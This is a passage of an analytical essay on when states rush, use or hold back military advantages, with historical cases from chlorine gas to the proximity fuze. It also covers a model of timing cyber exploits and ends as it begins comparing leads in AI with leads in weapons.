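What leaders thought they could do with the time seems to matter more. The United States could keep building bombs and bombers, so it would still be strong after losing its monopoly. Japan could not replace its oil, and Germany's leaders doubted they could match Russia's growth. In terms of the last section's example, the Americans could keep their later chances high by working on their own weapons, while the Germans and Japanese thought theirs would collapse.

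Israel's attacks are different, because Israel was not running out of resources. Its leaders thought that a rival's bomb would be intolerable and that they could prevent or delay it with acceptable consequences. American officials thought much the same of a Chinese bomb in 1963, but by late 1964 they had concluded that they could tolerate it. A state therefore seems most likely to attack if waiting looks hopeless, or if it expects a limited attack to do it less harm than a threat it can't accept.

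The target's ability to retaliate also matters. In both 1960s cases, an attack would have risked a major war with a country as large as China, and the danger was greater in 1969 because China already had nuclear weapons. Iraq could do little to Israel in return in 1981. Iran could do more in 2025, so the attack on it supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states will accept serious consequences. Help from others may also affect the decision. Kennedy and the Soviet Union each sounded out the other superpower, and neither got the answer they wanted.

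These conditions come from seven cases whose outcomes are known, so historians can easily conclude that the leaders of a state that attacked must have felt desperate. A better test would apply the conditions to cases chosen without knowing the outcome, but that requires a list of windows that closed without a war as well as those that led to one.

### Counting windows that nobody used

Lindley's 29% is the share of wars that were pre-emptive or preventive, not the chance that a state with a closing window will attack. The same 23 wars could have come from 50 windows, which would mean states attacked nearly half the time, or from 1,000 windows, which would mean they attacked about 2% of the time.

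There is no obvious way to count windows. In the table above, states attacked in four cases out of seven. But if each year of American nuclear advantage from 1945 to 1954 counts as a separate window, they attacked in four out of 16. Counting by year makes sense if leaders reconsider every year whether to attack, but then one long rivalry accounts for 10 of the 16 windows.

Many unused windows are also hard to notice. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany had a much better chance of defeating Russia and its ally France then than it would have in 1914, but it did not attack. Historians would probably discuss that missed chance much less if Germany had stayed at peace in 1914 too.

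Nuclear programmes give a rough idea of the proportion. About 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and attackers have struck facilities linked to the programmes of four: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iraq also fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear facility in 1991, but none landed near it. Some of these attacks happened in wars that had other causes. Most of the roughly 30 countries never had their facilities attacked, although several had enemies able to attack them. Fuhrmann mentions Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was on poor terms with Israel. Israel did not attack it, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

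The records can mislead in the other direction too. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, notes that governments that attack always describe their actions as preventive or pre-emptive. Lists of preventive wars therefore include some wars of ambition for which the attacker's excuse survived in the archives. A leader who sees a closing window and decides to do nothing may leave no record of that decision.

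## When have militaries used new weapons before they were ready?

Most new weapons are first used in a war that has already started. Commanders then have to choose between using what the factories have delivered and waiting for more weapons or more reliable ones. In several of the best-known cases of early use, the army or government was ahead of its enemies with the weapon, but fear of losing that lead was rarely the reason it rushed.

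### Chlorine at Ypres

By the end of 1914, ordinary shells were doing little against soldiers in deep trenches on the Western Front. The German army tried chemical irritants first. In October 1914 it fired one at British and Indian troops, who did not notice it, and in January 1915 it used a tear gas on the Russian front that did not vaporize in the cold. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it into the enemy's trenches. Jones explains in *Walking the Five Battles of Ypres, 28th September* that the Germans believed the Allies' chemical industries were too small for them to reply in kind.

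With such a long lead, Germany could have waited, but General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, pressed for an early attack. *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007) presents a translation of the German official history, which gives his reasons. He wanted to find out whether gas worked and to hide the movement of troops to the Eastern Front. His headquarters trusted gas too little to use it in the main offensive there, because a change in the wind could have upset the timetable. The official history also says that Germany feared French gas weapons, though the translation's editors consider that part apologetic.

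The wind at Ypres usually blew towards the German lines. The German army planned to attack in early March, moved many of its chlorine cylinders to another sector and postponed the attack repeatedly. On 22 April it was ready at dawn but had to wait until early evening for the wind. It then released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from some 5,700 cylinders. Most of the French troops in the gas's path fled, and by nightfall the Germans had advanced about two and a half miles and captured 51 guns. They had opened a wide gap in the Allied line, but it was getting dark and they had only part of one division in reserve.

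Emil Ilse, the chief of staff of the army that made the attack, wrote in 1931 that he had asked for another division and Falkenhayn had refused. Falkenhayn had few troops to spare, doubted that the gas would work and didn't want a division to sit idle for weeks waiting for the wind. The official historians found nothing in their files to confirm Ilse's claim, and he had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. But Falkenhayn admitted in his memoirs that the necessary reserves weren't ready.

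Falkenhayn's decision made sense if the attack was only a test and a diversion, but the test was very large and gave away the surprise. Allied soldiers were soon breathing through pads soaked in neutralizing solutions, and when the Germans released gas again on 2 May, it had little effect. Britain first attacked with chlorine at Loos on 25 September, five months after the German attack. That attack also failed and put more than 2,500 British soldiers in hospital as gas cases. Over the whole war, though, the wind helped the Allies, who made more than three quarters of the gas-cloud attacks by Britain, France and Germany.

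Haber was more realistic about Germany's next lead, mustard gas. According to Jones, he reportedly warned that Germany should use it only if it was certain to win within a year, because after that the Allies would have their own and Germany would run out of uniforms to replace the contaminated ones. Germany began using it in July 1917 anyway, and the Allies were making it within a year.

### Tanks at Flers and Cambrai

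Britain's first tanks reached France in the summer of 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. According to the Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*, General Douglas Haig, the British commander, decided to use them as soon as possible, although his staff wanted to wait until there were enough for a mass attack. Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development* quotes a contemporary who said that Winston Churchill, one of the tanks' main supporters, wanted to wait for about a thousand. General William Robertson, the head of the army in London, was doubtful about using them at all, and called them a "somewhat desperate innovation" in a letter that Cooper quotes in *Haig's War Diaries*.

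The tanks attacked near the villages of Flers and Courcelette on 15 September. The Tank Museum says that the army earmarked 49, of which 32 made it to the start line and 18 went into action. *The evolution of British tactical and operational tank doctrine and training* (Ventham, 2016) cites a different count, with 48 fit for action, 36 reaching the assembly point, 30 starting and 21 fighting. The National Army Museum says that only 15 moved into no man's land when the attack began. On any of these counts, more than half the tanks did not fight. The crews had little training, and many of the men had never been in a battle. The British took both villages and advanced about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front, but they didn't break through.

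At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the British attacked with 378 fighting tanks over much firmer ground and without the usual long bombardment. They advanced up to five miles in a day. Breakdowns and ditches stopped about 30% of the tanks on the first day, and German guns hit 65 more, but about 200 were still running that evening. But the British had few reserves to follow up, and ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and retook much of the ground.

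History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* calls revealing the tank early the most serious charge against Haig. The Spectator (1956) defended him, arguing that the Germans were weakened, winter was coming, and one more push might have broken their line. So Haig did think his time was limited, but because of the weather and the state of the German army, not because he feared Germany would soon build its own tanks.

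The disclosure also did less harm than his critics suggest. Germany began work on a tank within a few months but built only about 20 and didn't use them until March 1918. More than a year after Flers, the British still surprised the Germans at Cambrai by using tanks in large numbers.

Early use also taught the British what they would have struggled to learn in training. Ventham notes that before Flers, ideas about how to use tanks were based on guesswork. The battle also won support for tanks, and within days Haig asked for a thousand more. Churchill's plan would have worked only if the government had kept paying for hundreds of tanks that had never fought.

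Waiting would have given the crews time to train with the infantry, which alone might have justified a delay of some months. But the success at Cambrai also owed much to new artillery methods, which let the guns hit their targets without first firing ranging shots that would have warned the Germans. A thousand tanks in early 1917 would not have had that help. Haig's decision to use tanks early achieved little on the day, but it was probably not the blunder it seems when compared with Cambrai.

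### Magnetic mines

Germany entered the Second World War with a mine that lay on the seabed and exploded when it detected a ship's magnetic field. Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany’s Magnetic Sea Mines* explains that Britain had its own magnetic mine, which was more reliable, but Germany had a larger stockpile and could lay its mines from the air. The German mines worked well, but Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, released too few aircraft to drop them in a large campaign.

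In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped a mine onto mudflats near Shoeburyness, on the Thames estuary. The Australian War Memorial dates this to the evening of the 23rd, though *"De-gaussing" Ships in New Zealand*, a wartime account, gives the 22nd. Soldiers fired a few shots at the mine but luckily did no damage. Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry and his team defused it at low tide, and scientists took the fuse apart.

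The navy could now protect ships by degaussing them, which meant fitting them with electric cables that cancelled most of their magnetism. Germany's lead was smaller than it looked because the navy had done its own work on magnetic mines before the war. That work, according to The Engineer's *November 1945*, had laid the foundations for degaussing, and it was part of the reason the navy could protect ships quickly.

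Once the Germans started dropping the mine near the coast, they could hardly have kept it secret for long, because one would eventually land where the British could reach it. They would have done better to wait until they could lay many at once, so that Britain lost more ships before it found a defence.

### The atomic bomb

#### The imagined race with Germany

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. The United States began its bomb project largely because of that fear. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Americans thought Germany might be two years ahead. Unless they had evidence to the contrary, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them.

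The Americans' fear that Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb was reasonable at first. NIST, the American government's standards institute, says that Germany had a two-year lead before its programme slowed down. But the Nuclear Museum notes that by late 1942 Germany had concluded that an attempt to make a bomb would probably fail, and it never built anything like the huge American factories. The Americans went on believing in the German lead long after it had gone.

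Secrecy helped this belief persist. The Americans couldn't tell their own military intelligence officers anything about atomic energy, so those officers didn't know what to look for in Germany. General Groves, who ran the American bomb project, set up a mission called Alsos to investigate Germany's work. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found German papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in research on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later remark that this was eight months before the first American test.

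#### Why the work continued

The project didn't slow down at that point, though it could have if its purpose was to beat Germany to the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer a threat, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The bomb might still shorten the war with Japan. The project was on its way to costing about $2 billion, and its leaders knew that Congress would expect results for the money. Many of the scientists wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered, but together they kept the project going at full speed after the original reason for it had disappeared.

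Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June a committee of senior officials recommended using the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Later that month a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, argued for demonstrating it first in an uninhabited place. They expected the American lead to last only a few years and saw this as a reason for restraint, because they thought a surprise attack would make it harder to agree on international control. Advisers who opposed a demonstration worried, among other things, that the bomb might fail in front of the Japanese.

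#### From the first test to Hiroshima

The Americans had two atomic bomb designs. One fired a piece of uranium into another piece, and the designers were so confident in it, and had so little uranium, that they never tested it. The other used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, which was much harder. They tested the plutonium design in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, after working hard to have a result in time for Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the next day.

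On 25 July 1945 the army ordered its bomber force to drop the first atomic bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop others as soon as they were ready, so nobody had to make a new decision about the second bomb. American aircraft dropped an untested uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, three weeks after the test of the plutonium design, and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The next day Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. Groves expected to have another ready about a week later.

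Both bombs worked, so they were more mature than the early tanks. But the uranium bomb might have exploded if the aircraft had crashed on take-off, so William Parsons, the officer in charge of it, loaded the explosive charge during the flight. The bombs were also very scarce.

If the United States had waited a few more weeks, the designers could have run more tests and the government could have seen how Japan reacted to the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August. The American invasion was not due until November. But people were dying every day in the fighting and under Japanese occupation. Historians still argue about whether Japan would have surrendered soon without the atomic bombs, and about how much a wish to impress the Soviet Union affected the American decision.

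The approaching end of the war explains the timing of the atomic bombings better than fear of losing the atomic lead does. A bomb that arrived after Japan surrendered couldn't have helped end the war, whereas American leaders expected their lead to last for years. Four years later, when the United States was about to lose its monopoly, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

Stalin knew about the American bomb project from his spies. After Hiroshima, he saw how much the bomb mattered, and within two weeks he set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet programme. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, based largely on stolen information. So the attack on Hiroshima probably helped the Soviet programme more by making it urgent than by showing scientists how to build a bomb.

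### The V-2 and haste by the losing side

Germany led the world in rockets while it was losing the Second World War. Its V-2 could carry about a tonne of explosive some 200 miles, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. According to a wartime assessment of the rocket reproduced by Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, German technicians would probably prefer to wait until their designs were more complete, but Hitler might well overrule them.

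Hitler gave the rocket top priority in the summer of 1943, and factories prepared to mass-produce it while engineers were still changing the design. Many test rockets broke up in the air. The Germans didn't fire the V-2 at Paris and London until September 1944, three months after the Allies landed in Normandy. Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the programme, blamed earlier fights over priority for much of the delay, but *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority* rejects his account. Even after the rocket had top priority, the engineers couldn't find its faults on schedule.

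The Germans fired about 3,000 V-2s, which killed some 2,700 people in Britain and well over a thousand in Belgium. Even more people died building them as forced labourers. The rockets had little effect on the war. Another article on Weapons and Warfare argues that the missile came "too early", because Germany had neither the warhead nor the electronics to make it effective. A few more months of work would not have solved that problem. Germany's enemies gained the most from the V-2, because the United States and the Soviet Union took the rockets and many of the engineers after the war.

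Desperate leaders can have a rational motive for this kind of haste. In the second section's worked example, a leader whose alternative is bad enough deploys a system even though it expects the system to do more harm than good. By 1944 the Nazi leaders had little to lose from a weapon that failed. But the V-2 still took a great many workers and a lot of material away from better weapons.

Rushing a weapon could also kill the people testing it. In September 1944 the German air ministry asked for a cheap jet fighter that factories could build in large numbers. Heinkel flew one, the He 162, three months later. On its second flight, four days after the first, faulty glue caused a wing to break apart, and the pilot died. Few He 162s reached combat before Germany surrendered.

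### Missile defence in 2004

A government can rush a weapon into service in peacetime, without an enemy forcing it to. On 17 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding a system in 2004 to shoot down long-range missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* said the system was meant to stop missiles that North Korea might deploy in the future, and called for a halt until there had been realistic tests.

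In 2000 the Pentagon's testing office had made 50 recommendations on how to test such a system. *Missile Defense*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Missile Defense Agency was acting on most of the recommendations about flight tests but would not finish carrying out many of them before September 2004. GAO also reported that production delays had set flight tests back by more than ten months. Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's chief tester, wrote that it wasn't clear what abilities the system would have demonstrated before it went on duty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In April 2004 GAO concluded that the system's effectiveness would be "largely unproven" when it went on duty, according to the Arms Control Association.

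The agency postponed the tests but largely kept to the deadline. GAO found that by the end of September 2004 the agency had done the work needed to field a first version, though with fewer parts than planned. In December an interceptor failed to launch in the first flight test in two years. *The Pathetic State of National Missile Defense* (Isaacs, 2005) notes that the agency was still due to finish installing ten interceptors the following month.

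In 2006 GAO blamed time pressure for the decision to develop, build and field the system all at once, before testing it from end to end. It contrasted this with other projects at the same agency that weren't being fielded yet, such as an airborne laser. On those, the agency followed the more careful practice of proving that a technology worked before going further, so its caution depended on whether it had a deadline.

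Supporters of early fielding argued that a limited defence was better than none and that the agency could improve it over time. This was a fair argument if North Korea was about to have a missile that could reach the United States, but it didn't successfully test one of intercontinental range until 2017. The agency also learned much less from interceptors sitting in silos than the British had learned from using tanks in battle, so it still had to learn most of what it needed from tests.

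### What hurried them

War made waiting more harmful in every case except missile defence, but it doesn't fully explain why militaries used weapons before they were ready. In the spring of 1915, Falkenhayn used gas at Ypres, where failure would do little harm, but refused to use it in the east, where an important offensive would depend on it.

Political deadlines affected both the first atomic test and missile defence. The physicists had a bomb to test by the time of the Potsdam meeting, and the test would have shown them if it didn't work, but the Missile Defense Agency met its deadline by fielding a system without finding out whether it worked.

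Learning from real use is a better reason to hurry, but the enemy learns too. The British gained from using tanks early because Germany needed a long time to build its own. Germany gained much less from using chlorine early because simple pads could protect Allied soldiers. Britain also learned a great deal from a single German magnetic mine. A small early trial therefore makes most sense when the weapon is hard to copy and hard to defend against.

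Institutional momentum is harder to prove, because people who keep working on a weapon can usually give other reasons. The atomic bomb is the clearest of these six cases. The United States started the project because it feared a German bomb, but work continued at the same pace after the Americans learned that Germany didn't have one.

The table shows how far each case involved a leader that was afraid of being caught.

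| Weapon | Was its owner ahead? | Did fear of being caught hurry its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Yes, and it expected to stay ahead | Probably not |
| Tanks | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Magnetic mines | Partly | Unclear |
| Atomic bomb | Yes, though it long thought it was behind | No, but fear of a German lead hurried its development |
| V-2 | Yes in rockets, but it was losing the war | No |
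| Missile defence | Yes | No, it feared a future North Korean missile |

None of the six is a clear example of a leader rushing because its lead was about to end. Mustard gas comes closer, because Haber apparently warned how long the advantage would last, but the German army's immediate reason for using it was to disrupt the attacks it expected from the Allies that summer.

Six famous cases also can't show how often leaders rush. Historians remember Flers partly because it was the first tank battle, and it looks premature partly because tanks later did better at Cambrai. If the tanks had broken through in 1916, Haig might now be famous for his foresight. The uranium bomb was untested when the Americans dropped it, yet few people call it premature, because it worked. Weapons held back until they were ready are also easier to overlook, since there was no early failure to write about.

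Comparisons within one organisation avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on which battles became famous. Falkenhayn made two decisions about gas, and was more cautious when more depended on the weapon. The agency in GAO's comparison of missile defence projects was less cautious when it had a deadline.

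## Why have some leaders held a new weapon back?

Enemies learned a lot from Germany's early use of magnetic mines and Britain's early use of tanks. A leader who expects this may hold back a working weapon because it will improve or because using it later would achieve more.

### When to spend a surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Axelrod treats new weapons, cracked codes and double agents as examples of the same problem. Each can surprise an opponent, but using it may reveal it, so its owner has to decide whether to save it for a more important occasion. Waiting too long is also a mistake. In Axelrod's illustrative dice game, a player on average wins $7 by stopping at the first roll and $8.25 by waiting for at least a three, but loses $3 by holding out for a six.

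Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the idea to attacks on computers. Their typical weapon is a zero-day exploit, a way into a system through a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The best time to use it depends on

- the stakes, or how much the attacker would gain by using it now,
- its stealth, S, the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it, and
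- its persistence, P, the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker keeps it.

The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones. Its best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the exploit whenever the stakes, s, are at least that high. If G is the average gain when it does so, and w is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today, the exploit's value is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

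In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving the year. Suppose P is 0.8, so S is 0.4. An attacker who waits for stakes of at least 3 has a two-thirds chance of using the exploit in any year, and gains 4.5 on average when it does. The top of the formula is then 3 and the bottom is 0.52, so the exploit is worth 5.77. The table shows its value under several policies.

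| Persistence | Use at any stakes | Wait for 3 or more | Wait for 4 or more | Wait for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 2.68 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 5.47 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 2.94 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.50 | 7.69 | 5.71 |

The attacker should use the exploit at once if it will probably stop working within a year anyway. When P is 0.8, using the exploit lowers the chance of still having it next year by 0.4, a loss of 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. Using it is therefore worthwhile when the stakes are 3, but not when they are 2.

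Unlike greater persistence, greater stealth makes waiting less attractive. If P stays at 0.8 but S rises to 0.7, the attacker should use the exploit at any stakes, because the exploit will probably survive to be used again. Rare but very important events make waiting more attractive. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker in the original example should wait for stakes of at least 8, the equivalent of a four on the die. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times, since an enemy may be saving its best weapons.

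#### How well the model fits

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four zero-day exploits, and defenders might have found and closed any of them, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers had also hidden it well, and it went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, the attackers should have used it early, as they apparently did.

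Axelrod and Iliev's example of premature use is China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute over a trawler captain detained by Japan. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which electronics companies need, and could probably have kept that position for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in new sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China lost the ability to coerce others in this way again. That judgement now looks too strong, because in 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports during a trade dispute with the United States and disrupted car production in several countries. The restrictions still worked because the target countries had been slow to reduce their dependence on Chinese supply.

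A critic on a University of Kent blog objected that anyone using the model has to guess the probabilities and put numbers on stakes that nobody can measure. In the case studies, Axelrod and Iliev are also free to choose P and S afterwards. For example, to explain why China used its tools for everyday spying instead of saving them, they suggest that China may have expected the tools to stop working soon. The model can explain almost any timing this way, so it is more useful for working out what a leader would have to believe for waiting to make sense.

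### A better weapon or a better moment

The exploit in the model never improves, so its owner is waiting for a better moment, whereas the leader in the second section's worked example was waiting for a better system. An outside observer can have trouble telling the two apart. If the exploit became 25% more effective with each year it went unused, the effect in the formula would be the same as raising P from 0.8 to 1.0 while S stays at 0.4, and the attacker should wait for stakes of 4 instead of 3.

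The event that ends the wait helps to show why a leader was waiting. A leader waiting for a better system should act when tests show that the system is good enough, or when a rival is about to catch up. One waiting for a better moment may act even if the weapon hasn't changed, because a battle has become critical or the secret is about to get out.

The owner may also fear that an enemy will copy the weapon. If the harm to the owner from a copy is 2, the attacker in the example with P at 0.8 should again wait for stakes of 4 instead of 3. The owner can make early use more attractive by preparing defences against the copy, even if it doesn't improve the weapon. Britain prepared such defences for a radar-jamming device in the Second World War.

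### Window

"Window" was the British codename for strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. According to The History Man at Large's *Window and the RAF* (2011), trials began in 1941 and the system was ready by early 1942. But British bombers didn't use it until the night of 24 July 1943, because the government feared that Germany would copy it and blind British radar. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes that Germany had considered the same idea and held back for the same reason.

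Jack Furner, in *100 Group*, describes the argument in Britain over whether to use Window, the foil dropped to confuse radar. Furner was flying in bombers at the time and later became an air vice-marshal. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, objected until it had evidence that a new radar for its night fighters could tell aircraft from foil. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, also had doubts, and the invasion of Sicily caused a further delay. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, wanted to use Window throughout.

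The foil hardly changed during the wait, but the circumstances did. By 1943 most German bombers were in Russia, leaving fewer to exploit a copy against Britain, and Britain had many more bombers to protect. Britain had also used the delay to prepare for losing the secret by modifying its own radars. Germany wasted the time. O'Dell recounts in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that Hermann Göring was so alarmed by the results of German trials in 1942 that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked.

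#### Did the delay pay?

Britain sent 791 bombers to Hamburg on the first night and lost 12, or 1.5%, compared with 7.2% on a raid there in similar weather a year earlier. It attacked three more times in the next ten days to exploit the advantage while it lasted. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of an official history, puts the losses over all four raids at 87 of 3,095 aircraft, about 2.8%. Furner gives an average loss rate of about 5% for the period just before, which would have meant losing about 155 aircraft. By that rough comparison, Window saved around 70 bombers. The raids killed some 37,000 people in Hamburg.

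German fighters adapted within weeks. They hunted for bombers by eye and used the cloud of foil to locate the bomber stream as a whole. At the end of August, Britain lost 7.6% of the aircraft it sent to raid Berlin, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*. By early 1944 most German night fighters had a new radar that the foil didn't affect.

That quick recovery is a good reason to save such a device until it can do the most damage, as Britain did. But Window remained useful against the radars that aimed anti-aircraft guns. One night in March 1944, when strong winds scattered the foil and the bombers, Britain lost 72 aircraft, 50 of them to radar-guided guns by O'Dell's account. By waiting to use Window, Britain had gone without that protection for more than a year.

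The feared German copy of the foil did little harm. German crews dropped foil over Britain during a bombing campaign from January to May 1944, but Germany still lost more than 300 aircraft. British preparations may have worked, or the German bomber force may have been too weak by then for foil to matter.

Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, said after the war that Britain had started using Window at exactly the right time, according to Weapons and Warfare. He thought that German industry could have produced enough radar sets resistant to Window if Britain had used it earlier, but was too busy by July 1943. Kammhuber had a motive for saying so, since Window had wrecked his defence system. Even so, the delay as a whole probably helped Britain. The case for waiting through the last few months is weaker, because Bomber Command lost more than 800 aircraft attacking the Ruhr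 between March and July 1943.

### The proximity fuze

The Allies used the proximity fuze early in places where the enemy was unlikely to recover one. The fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that detonated the shell near its target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit or an accurate guess about timing. An American cruiser first used it to shoot down a Japanese aircraft in January 1943.

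The Allies kept the fuze out of land battles because an enemy could recover a shell that failed to explode on land, while one fired at sea would sink. They particularly feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against large Allied bomber formations. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the fuze had high stealth at sea and low stealth on land, so the American navy could use it routinely while the army waited.

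The Allies relaxed the rule in the summer of 1944 so that guns defending Britain against V-1 flying bombs could use the proximity fuze. The guns engaged most of the bombs near the coast. In October the Allies approved the fuze for artillery in Europe, and American gunners fired it in large numbers from December, during the German offensive in the Ardennes. Shells could now burst above soldiers sheltering in trenches. Germany had little time left to mass-produce a copy, even if it had recovered a fuze and understood it.

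This delay protected a secret and also gave the fuze time to mature. The navy's experience helped engineers make it more reliable, and factories increased production from hundreds a day in 1942 to tens of thousands a day by the end of 1944. Soldiers in Normandy had to fight without it. But the Allies got much of the benefit early, and Germany never put a similar fuze into service, so the restriction seems to have been worthwhile. A leader can copy this approach only if it has somewhere to use the weapon without revealing the secret.

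### Germany's nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936. It was far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. Germany later made about 12,000 tonnes of it but never used it in battle.

In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, how Germany's chemical weapons compared with the Allies'. Ambros said after the war that he had told Hitler the Allies could make more mustard gas than Germany and probably also had the nerve agent tabun, since scientists had published the underlying chemistry decades earlier. But the Allies had studied only a much weaker relative of tabun, and they learned what Germany had when they captured some in 1945.

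Germany already had its new weapon and didn't know it was years ahead. The Germans held back because they thought their enemies would respond with the same weapon. The Americans, who didn't yet have an atomic bomb, had hurried to build one because they wrongly believed Germany was ahead. A leader that overestimates its rival may therefore rush to develop a weapon and then be afraid to use it.

We can't rely too heavily on Ambros's account, because he was on the losing side and later stood trial for war crimes. Hitler also had reasons to hold back that didn't depend on tabun. Churchill had publicly promised in 1942 to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and by 1943 the Allies had far more bombers to do it with. The German army also relied on horses, which were hard to protect from gas. Moral objections are an unlikely explanation, since his government was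 murdering huge numbers of people with gas in its camps.

Holding back its nerve agents gave Germany time to build a bigger stockpile, but the main purpose was to avoid retaliation. It is hard to say whether waiting served even the German government's interests. Nerve agents might have defeated the Normandy landings, because the Allies had not prepared for such a weapon. But the Allies could still have retaliated by dropping mustard gas and phosgene on crowded cities, so Germany might have done worse by attacking, even if it had known that the Allies had no nerve agents. Some Nazi leaders wanted to use the nerve agent tabun near the end of the war, when they had little left to lose, but Hitler never ordered it.

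### British warships before and after 1906

Britain had the world's largest navy for most of the nineteenth century, so a new kind of warship could make more of its ships obsolete than any other country's. In 1858 Baldwin Walker, who oversaw the navy's ship designs, argued that Britain had no interest in introducing expensive new types until a foreign navy forced it to. Economists similarly find that an established firm gains less from a new product if that product mainly replaces sales of its old one.

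France was more willing than Britain to experiment. In 1859 it launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, which had a wooden hull covered with iron plates. Britain responded the next year with *Warrior*, which was larger and faster and had an iron hull. Britain soon had more ironclads than France.

The policy let Britain learn from a rival's design, produce a better one, and postpone the expense of replacing a fleet that was still useful. It worked because Britain had the shipyards to catch up quickly and its engineers had been testing armour for years. Even so, *Gloire* caused alarm in Britain, and the policy could have failed badly if war had broken out before *Warrior* was ready.

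In 1906 Britain abandoned this caution and launched *Dreadnought*. Most battleships of the time had four heavy guns and many smaller ones, but *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, had it built in little more than a year, saving time by using gun mountings ordered for other ships. The rushed ship had an imperfect design, and smoke from a funnel could blind the men who directed the guns from the mast.

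*Dreadnought* made Britain's older battleships look obsolete, including some that were almost new. Critics complained that Britain had thrown away a lead of about two to one over Germany and invited it to start again on nearly equal terms. Fisher's defenders replied that the lead was disappearing anyway. An Italian designer had publicly proposed a similar ship in 1903, the United States had approved two in 1905, and Japan had begun one that it planned to arm in much the same way. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the idea had little persistence left, and Britain couldn't preserve the value of its old fleet by not building the new ship.

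Going first also affected what Germany built. Germany had to redesign its battleships and widen the Kiel Canal, and it didn't start its first ship of the new type until the summer of 1907. Axelrod makes the related point in a footnote that a country expecting a long peace may do better to reveal a resource and influence its rival's military spending than to save the resource for a war.

Britain still had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two of Germany's in 1914, so it kept its lead, though a smaller one and at enormous expense. It might also have kept its lead by letting the Americans or Japanese build the first dreadnought, since British shipyards were still very fast. But waiting would have been riskier than in 1859, because several countries were now close to building such a ship and Britain could not be sure how quickly Germany would follow.

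## How does a lead in AI differ from a lead in weapons?

A lead in AI is harder to measure than a lead in weapons. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany could count each other's dreadnoughts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often imprecise. Two rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

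### How far ahead are the leaders?

Amodei estimates that the leading American AI companies are within a few months of one another, and their order changes often. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google seemed far behind, but within about a year and a half it was competing seriously.

The American lead over China is longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index, and American developers have made every model that has led it since 2023.

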